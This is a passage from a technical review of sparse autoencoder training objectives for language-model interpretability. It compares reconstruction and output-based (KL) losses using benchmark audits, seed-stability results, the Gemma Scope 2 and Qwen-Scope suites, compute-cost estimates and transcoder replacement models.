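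SAEs that better preserve the model's predictions when inserted do not reliably score better either. Matryoshka SAEs preserved predictions less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but in the usual range of L0 they did best on five of the eight measures.

### Scores after fine-tuning and end-to-end training

Karvonen took ReLU and TopK SAEs from the SAEBench collection, all trained on Gemma-2-2B activations, and fine-tuned them on KL+MSE for 15 million tokens. The ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but did worse on SCR and TPP. The TopK SAEs changed by smaller amounts and less consistently. Their scores rose on SCR and TPP but fell on RAVEL and on unlearning, a test of removing knowledge about biology without damaging other abilities.

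Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs changed more because they start with worse reconstructions, which leaves more room to improve, and because shrinkage from the L1 penalty may have led them to learn less faithful latents. Correcting the size of latent values could help in RAVEL, where the edited activation passes through the model. But correcting their size alone can't explain the gain in probing, because a linear classifier learns its own scale and threshold for each latent. Fine-tuning must also have changed which tokens activate the latents, or how strongly the latents activate relative to one another.

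Karvonen separately evaluated the TopK SAEs trained on KL and squared error from the start. They reached about the same cross-entropy as SAEs fine-tuned after MSE training, but did notably worse on RAVEL, feature absorption, TPP and SCR. Because their loss included squared error, the result does not show how SAEs trained on KL alone would score.

Fine-tuning also slightly lowered TPP and SCR in this experiment, although it had raised both for the TopK SAEs from the SAEBench collection. The output objective therefore affected these two tasks inconsistently, even within one architecture.

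### Whether unshuffled data explains the lower scores

Karvonen suspects that the order of the training data lowered the scores of the end-to-end SAEs. Training on KL can't use shuffled activations, so each batch contains consecutive tokens from the same text, which tend to resemble one another. The SAEBench SAEs were first trained on shuffled activations.

However, the MSE-trained SAEs in Karvonen's comparison also trained on unshuffled data, with the same passages in the same order and one passage of 1,024 tokens per batch. They still scored higher, so unshuffled data alone can't explain the difference.

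Training with one passage per batch could do more harm when the loss includes KL. Karvonen's method rescales the KL term to equal the squared error in every batch, so with one passage per batch, a passage whose KL is already low gets as much total weight as one whose KL is high. Larger batches would average over these differences before the rescaling.

Karvonen tested batch size by fine-tuning TopK SAEs with 2 or 32 passages per batch and found only minor differences on SAEBench. This is some evidence against the explanation, but those SAEs had already learned their latents from shuffled activations. Training from scratch with different batch sizes, which Karvonen leaves to future work, would be a better test. A forum post, *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, ranks shuffling last among five training choices and suggests it may not matter. It covers only a one-layer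 model and evaluates SAEs by L0 and loss recovered, so it is weak evidence about interpretability.

Two other explanations are possible. The end-to-end SAEs may have been further from their best solution after 500 million tokens, as their results at k = 160 suggest, or the combined objective may favour latents that are worse for these tasks.

### An audit of the benchmarks

These comparisons are only as reliable as the benchmark tasks, which Chanin (2026) examined in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin ran the same SAE through the tasks five times with different random seeds, tracked how scores changed during training, and compared scores with the ground truth on synthetic data. The audit covered sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and automated interpretability, but not absorption or unlearning.

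The repeated runs show how much two scores must differ before the difference can be distinguished from noise in the test. The table gives the results for an SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The thresholds for SCR and TPP use Chanin's formula, 3.93 times the standard deviation, with Karvonen's setting, in which the test removes 20 latents.

| Task | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
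|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 20 latents removed | 0.263 | about 0.03 |
| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.045 | about 0.06 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the average score, so a single run could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero.

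SCR and TPP also have problems that averaging over more runs would not fix. When the test removed 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. SCR fell during training for two of four SAEs even when the test removed only 10 latents.

Chanin used synthetic data to compare the scores with how closely each SAE's latents matched the known features. Sparse probing with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with this match when the concept was a single feature that the SAE had room to learn. With 10 latents removed, the correlation was −0.03 for TPP and 0.65 for SCR. But SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower.

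Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Following this recommendation would exclude some of the most puzzling results about the two objectives, including the fall in both scores for fine-tuned ReLU SAEs and the rise for TopK SAEs. Karvonen found larger gains for TopK SAEs after choosing the best number of latents to remove in each case. Those gains are no more convincing, because a high SCR score can indicate a worse SAE when the test removes many latents.

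Two of the four low scores for end-to-end SAEs are also weak evidence, which leaves the scores on RAVEL and feature absorption. RAVEL is the stronger evidence of the two. Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka designs, each trained with three seeds, and RAVEL was one of seven measures out of 34 on which the designs clearly differed by more than random variation. Of the other six, four measured reconstruction and two came from the 113-dataset version of sparse probing.

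Fine-tuning on KL+MSE raised the RAVEL score for ReLU SAEs but lowered it for TopK SAEs. TopK SAEs trained on KL+MSE from the start scored notably worse than those trained on squared error first. This suggests that more training on the output makes TopK latents less useful for editing one fact without changing others. The finding needs to be repeated with several training seeds, because scores can vary more between training runs than between repeated tests of one SAE.

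The improvement in sparse probing for ReLU SAEs probably holds too. The five-dataset version of the benchmark is noisy and could not rank Chanin's similar SAEs consistently. But Karvonen compared the same SAEs before and after fine-tuning, so differences between training seeds don't affect the comparison. Karvonen also describes the gains as substantial.

### Tests that ignore the decoder

Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent still activated on the same tokens but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing and automated interpretability don't depend on the decoder, so the score for probing with five latents barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790.

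The interpretability test of Braun and colleagues uses only a latent's activations, so it also does not show whether explanations of latents describe what the latents do to the model's output. It shows only that explanations predict the activations of latents trained with the combined loss about as well as those of MSE-trained latents.

This omission is serious when comparing training objectives, because much of the benefit of fine-tuning on the output came from changing the reconstruction that a given set of active latents produces. Sparse probing and automated interpretability cannot detect such a change, whether it makes the latents more or less faithful, so their scores can stay the same even when the decoder changes substantially.

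### Comparisons with partly random SAEs

An SAE with largely random directions can also score highly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting weights and training the rest on squared error. One version froze the decoder, another froze the encoder, and a third let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their starting directions at 0.8 or higher. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

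| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

An SAE whose decoder was kept near its random initial values scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. The researchers conclude that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

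That conclusion is sound, but the SAEs with restricted decoders are less random than they may seem. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These SAEs also had fully trained encoders, and their probing and interpretability scores depend only on the encoder.

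Freezing the encoder is therefore the stricter check for those two tests, and it lowered scores more, leaving only about 30% of the latents with interpretability scores above 0.7. Across all the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the restricted ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Training improves the scores, but an SAE can achieve most of a typical score without it. A small difference between two objectives is therefore hard to interpret, even when it is larger than the noise.

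Like high explained variance, a low KL divergence does not guarantee meaningful latents. Inserting an SAE whose decoder was kept close to its random initialization produced about as much KL divergence as inserting a fully trained ReLU SAE.

The earlier synthetic result, in which SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, comes from the same paper. The activations had 100 dimensions and came from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much rarer than others, and the three SAE designs that produced this result found almost only the most frequent ones. A fourth design, TopK, explained about as much variance and recovered 43% of the features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three still recovered almost none.

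These results undermine explained variance as evidence for the activation objective, but they do not favour the output objective, which the researchers did not test. KL is also averaged over tokens, so a rare feature contributes little unless it has a large effect when it occurs. Training on the output might recover rare features that strongly affect particular predictions but miss many other rare features.

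### Training on the measure used for evaluation

Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, applies particularly to cross-entropy increase. If an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations also preserves the model's predictions, that is independent evidence that it has captured something the model uses. But an SAE trained on KL divergence will preserve predictions if training succeeds, whatever its latents represent.

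Braun and colleagues reply that a good explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible. This is convincing if the aim is to find latents that contain enough information to reproduce the output, but much less so if the aim is to identify the model's own units, because the latents of SAEs trained on KL alone vary a lot with the random seed.

The same objection applies to the activation objective. Training an SAE on MSE directly optimizes explained variance, and the synthetic results show that explained variance can be high even when the SAE is missing most of the features. Each objective therefore has an advantage on its own measure, so a fair comparison needs measures that neither objective optimizes.

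Error in later layers is an independent test of SAEs trained on KL alone, because their training loss does not include it, and they did badly on it. The combined loss does include that error, so a low value is no longer independent evidence. Seed stability and the interpretability of the latents are still independent tests, and SAEs trained with the combined loss did about as well on both as those trained with MSE. These results are the best available answer to the Goodhart objection, although they come mainly from one small model and an interpretability test that does not take the decoder into account.

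### Faithful latents may be harder to read

Low benchmark scores might also reflect how the model represents concepts. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end SAEs could represent the model's computation more faithfully and still score lower, because current tests give higher scores to latents that correspond neatly to human concepts. A model may have no separate unit for a person's profession or a city's country. An SAE that split the model's activations along those lines would be easier to use but would describe the model less accurately.

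This possibility makes it harder to treat readability as a measure of faithfulness, but a low score is not evidence for it, because poorly trained latents would also score badly. Supporting it would require separate evidence that the latents are faithful, such as stability between seeds or accurate predictions of what happens when researchers change several latents at once. SAEs trained on KL alone are not stable between seeds.

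The low RAVEL scores are harder to explain this way than low probing scores would be, because RAVEL measures the effect of latents through the model's later layers. If the model stores a city's country separately from its language, researchers should be able to use an SAE that found the model's units to change one without the other. The latents could be faithful despite these scores only if the model stores the two facts together. MSE-trained SAEs would then score higher because they divide the activation in a way the model does not.

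Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training SAEs with each objective on a network whose features and computations they already know, then checking which latents match the units the network uses. The synthetic benchmarks in the two 2026 studies cannot be used for this test because they generate activations directly and have no later layers to produce an output to train on.

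## What released autoencoders are trained on, and what each objective costs

Recent large SAE suites whose developers have described the training rely mainly on squared error. Training through the language model takes more compute, and many common uses of SAEs gain little from it.

### The objectives of released suites

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and a chat version. McDougall and colleagues trained its JumpReLU SAEs on squared error, then fine-tuned "a select few" on both squared error and KL, aiming for latents that matter to the model's predictions. They don't identify the fine-tuned SAEs or report any evaluation of them, and their tests of cross-entropy increase, unexplained variance and interpretability don't compare SAEs before and after fine-tuning.

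Users would also struggle to find the SAEs fine-tuned on the model's output. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the model card for one of the suite's repositories, lists folders by site, layer and type of autoencoder, but none for these SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the sparsity penalties and the Matryoshka loss but not the KL fine-tuning. It does call the chat-model SAEs "finetuned", but this means they started from the pretrained model's SAEs and continued training on conversations.

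Two suites from 2026 were trained to reconstruct activations, with no output objective. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained TopK SAEs on every layer of seven Qwen models to reconstruct the residual stream, with a small additional loss to prevent dead latents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs for three chat versions of Qwen3 on squared error and a penalty on L0.

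He et al. used cross-entropy only for evaluation. Averaged over layers, SAEs with a higher L0 generally preserved the model's predictions better by this measure, although their explained variance was nearly the same.

Braun and colleagues published fully end-to-end SAEs for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, hosts SAEs for many newer models, including Gemma 4 and Olmo 3, but its list of releases does not give their training objectives.

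### The weighted loss in Gemma Scope 2

The fine-tuning loss that McDougall and colleagues used is

(MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β), where α = MSE / (KL + 10⁻⁸)

The rescaling factor α is the one Karvonen used, and the researcher chooses β. A β of 0 gives ordinary MSE training, and a β of 1 gives Karvonen's loss.

Suppose a batch has a squared error of 0.2 and a KL of 0.004. Then α is 50, and the loss is 0.2 for any β. The table shows how much the loss would fall if training reduced either error by 10%, with α held at 50.

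| β | Loss | Fall if KL drops by 10% | Fall if squared error drops by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

β therefore sets the exchange rate between the two errors without changing the size of the loss. With β at 1, a 10% cut in KL is worth making if it raises the squared error by less than 10%. With β at 3, it is worth making if the squared error rises by less than 30%. The same β means the same exchange rate at every layer, even though the raw ratio of the two errors varies widely. McDougall and colleagues do not report which value they chose.

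The training loss on each batch is that batch's squared error, so researchers have to record KL separately to see whether it is improving.

### Why training through the model costs more

With MSE training, the language model can stop at the SAE's layer, and researchers can use the saved activations to train any number of SAEs. Karvonen estimates how much of this saving the output objective gives up, for six SAEs at a model's middle layer:

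1. Each training step needs two forward passes through the language model and one backward pass. Counting the backward pass as two forward passes, this costs four times as much as one forward pass.
2. The model has to run to its last layer to produce logits. Stopping at the middle layer would halve the cost, so this adds a factor of 2.
3. Each SAE changes the later activations in its own way, so the six SAEs cannot share one set of saved activations. This adds a factor of 6.

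Multiplying these factors gives 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times the compute for collecting activations. Karvonen presents this as an upper limit, and a careful implementation could use much less. A backward pass usually takes as much compute as two forward passes because it computes gradients for both activations and weights, but the language model's weights are frozen, so its backward pass takes only about as much as one. The layers before the SAE also produce the same result in both runs, so they need to run only once, and the gradient need not pass back through them.

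The first half of the model then takes half a forward pass of compute. The second half runs twice, which takes one more forward pass, and the backward pass takes another half, for a total of two. MSE training takes half a forward pass, so the output objective takes four times as much compute for one SAE, or 24 times for six. If all six trained on the same passages at the same time, they could also share the unmodified run, which would reduce the figure to about 14 times.

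Sharing forward passes among SAEs saves much more compute when a suite covers every layer. *Qwen-Scope* has 128 SAEs, two sparsity levels for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. With MSE training, one forward pass over a passage can supply activations for all of them. With the output objective, each SAE needs its own forward pass from its layer to the output and a backward pass to that layer, which together take about as much compute as one full forward pass on average. Including the shared run of the unmodified model, the total is equivalent to about 129 forward passes, compared with one for MSE training. Stopping the MSE forward pass early isn't possible because the suite includes the last layer.

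However, saved activations take a lot of storage. Each activation in Qwen3.5-27B has 5,120 entries, so at two bytes per entry, saving all 64 layers for a billion tokens would take about 655 terabytes. Google stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, according to an automated summary of its announcement by Endigest.

The output objective also rules out shuffling. This drawback is harder to express as a multiple of compute, because its effect on the finished SAE is uncertain.

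### Measured training times

In a later presentation, Braun and colleagues reported that end-to-end SAEs for GPT-2 small took 2.5 times as long to train as MSE-trained ones, within the 2 to 3.5 range given in their paper. These ratios are far below 48 partly because they compare SAEs trained one at a time, so they leave out the computation saved when several SAEs share activations. They are also lower because they include the SAE's own computation, which is about the same for both objectives.

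That computation is a large part of the total for GPT-2 small, because an SAE with 46,080 latents has about 71 million weights, more than half the language model's 124 million. An SAE for Qwen3.5-27B in Qwen-Scope has about 840 million weights, 3% of the model's 27 billion. Running the language model would take most of the compute there, so the ratio should be higher for large models than for GPT-2 small.

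Karvonen's halving of the training time through fine-tuning fits these measurements. Only 5% of the tokens went through the slower fine-tuning phase. If a token takes r times as long in that phase, the whole run takes 0.95 + 0.05r times as long as MSE training alone. This is half the time needed to put every token through the slower phase when r is about 2.1, close to the lower end of the range that Braun and colleagues measured. Karvonen did not stop the forward pass early during the MSE phase, so the possible saving is larger.

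The saving would also be larger for the six SAEs in Karvonen's estimate. With r at 48, fine-tuning on 5% of the tokens would multiply the compute for collecting activations by 3.35 instead of 48, a saving of 93%. If the SAEs were trained on 5 billion tokens, the same 25 million tokens of fine-tuning would add about 24% to the compute for MSE training. Fine-tuning largely answers the objection that the output objective takes too much compute, though it still requires running the full language model alongside the SAE.

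### Uses that need a faithful reconstruction

Many uses of SAEs never insert the reconstruction into the model. To steer a model, the Qwen Team adds a latent's direction to the original activation, which keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Their toxicity classifier only checks which latents are active. These methods do not directly benefit from a smaller error in the reconstruction, though an output objective might still give them better latents.

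An MSE-trained SAE can steer a model strongly, though not always precisely. He et al. added one latent's direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B and raised its refusal rate on one test of unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 95%. The refusal rate on safe prompts also rose, from 3.2% to 51.6%.

Fidelity matters more for circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a model combine to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers can write each activation exactly as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error:

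x = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + ε

Here c is the decoder's fixed offset, zᵢ and dᵢ are the value and direction of latent i, and ε is the SAE's reconstruction error. Let g be the gradient of a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference between a correct and an incorrect answer. To first order, latent i contributes zᵢgᵀdᵢ to the measure, and the error contributes gᵀε. Researchers include ε in the circuit as an "error node" so that the contributions add up correctly.

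If the latents contribute 6 units and the error node contributes 4, 40% of the effect passes through an uninterpreted vector. Karvonen notes that the error node is often among the most important contributors, but it is unclear what information it contains.

Karvonen expects fine-tuning with the output objective to improve circuit analysis, because it reduces errors mainly in directions that affect predictions, but did not test this. The benefit may be small for a rare behaviour, because KL is averaged over ordinary text. Circuit analysis also follows effects on latents in later layers, and training on KL alone changes later activations a great deal. It could therefore shrink the error's effect on the output while increasing its effect on those latents. Adding squared error or downstream reconstruction to the loss makes this less likely.

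### Replacing several layers at once

Some circuit analysis uses transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder takes the input of a model's feedforward sublayer and predicts that sublayer's output as a sparse sum of latents. Google DeepMind recommends the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 for circuit analysis, and the fine-tuning loss of McDougall and colleagues applies to them too. Researchers can build a "replacement model" by replacing every feedforward sublayer with a transcoder, but errors accumulate from layer to layer. Karvonen cites replacement models that match the original model's output in only about half of cases, even for fairly simple behaviours.

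Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested whether training on KL solves this problem. They trained transcoders for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using KL alone and between 8 and 32 active latents per layer. In one version, each transcoder received the original model's activations, and in another, it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. In a third, they trained each layer's transcoder separately. The table shows how much the transcoders raised cross-entropy.

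| Training set-up | Tested in the same set-up | Tested in a different set-up |
|---|---|---|
| All layers replaced, original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with inputs containing earlier errors |
| All layers replaced, inputs containing earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, with original inputs |
| One layer replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four layers replaced |

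A transcoder that accurately copied its sublayer should work about equally well in each set-up. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained together had learned both to approximate the original computation and to compensate for one another's errors. A circuit built from them could include corrections that the original model never makes, even though its predictions are good.

Training each layer separately largely avoided this, so the compensation seems to come from joint training more than from KL itself. The test did not include MSE-trained transcoders, so it doesn't show whether they would do better. It also used KL without squared error, and a short KL+MSE fine-tuning phase may allow less compensation. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the transcoders with their own method, which breaks down the model's weights instead of its activations. Their method gave similar results in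 every set-up, but the best transcoders beat it when tested in the set-up they were trained in.

### Adoption as evidence about the latents

Compute and intended use could explain why developers prefer squared error, so their preference does not show that MSE-trained latents are closer to the features the model uses. None of the suites' papers compares the two objectives on this question. The suites' choices are also not fully independent, since He and colleagues follow the methods of the original Gemma Scope and chose JumpReLU partly because of its results there.

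Compute probably doesn't fully explain why McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned only a few SAEs. They also trained autoencoders that span several layers, whose compute grows with the square of the number of layers unless special methods reduce it. Fine-tuning each SAE on a few million tokens would have added only modestly to the compute for the smaller models. They give no reason for fine-tuning so few, but they may have judged the benefit too small or uncertain, especially since Karvonen had already found mixed benchmark results. Google DeepMind had also made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, which would favour an established method.

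Seed stability gives more direct evidence. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained single-layer transcoders with different seeds, the average similarity between the closest latents was 0.81 with MSE and 0.44 with KL. For transcoders that write to several layers, it was 0.61 with MSE and 0.35 with KL. This extends the earlier result for GPT-2 small to another kind of autoencoder. The KL-trained transcoders used BatchTopK, so an L1 penalty cannot explain their low stability.

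Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct one. If so, two KL-trained dictionaries could differ and both be faithful. The greater stability of MSE training might then come from the variance of the activations rather than from how the model uses them.
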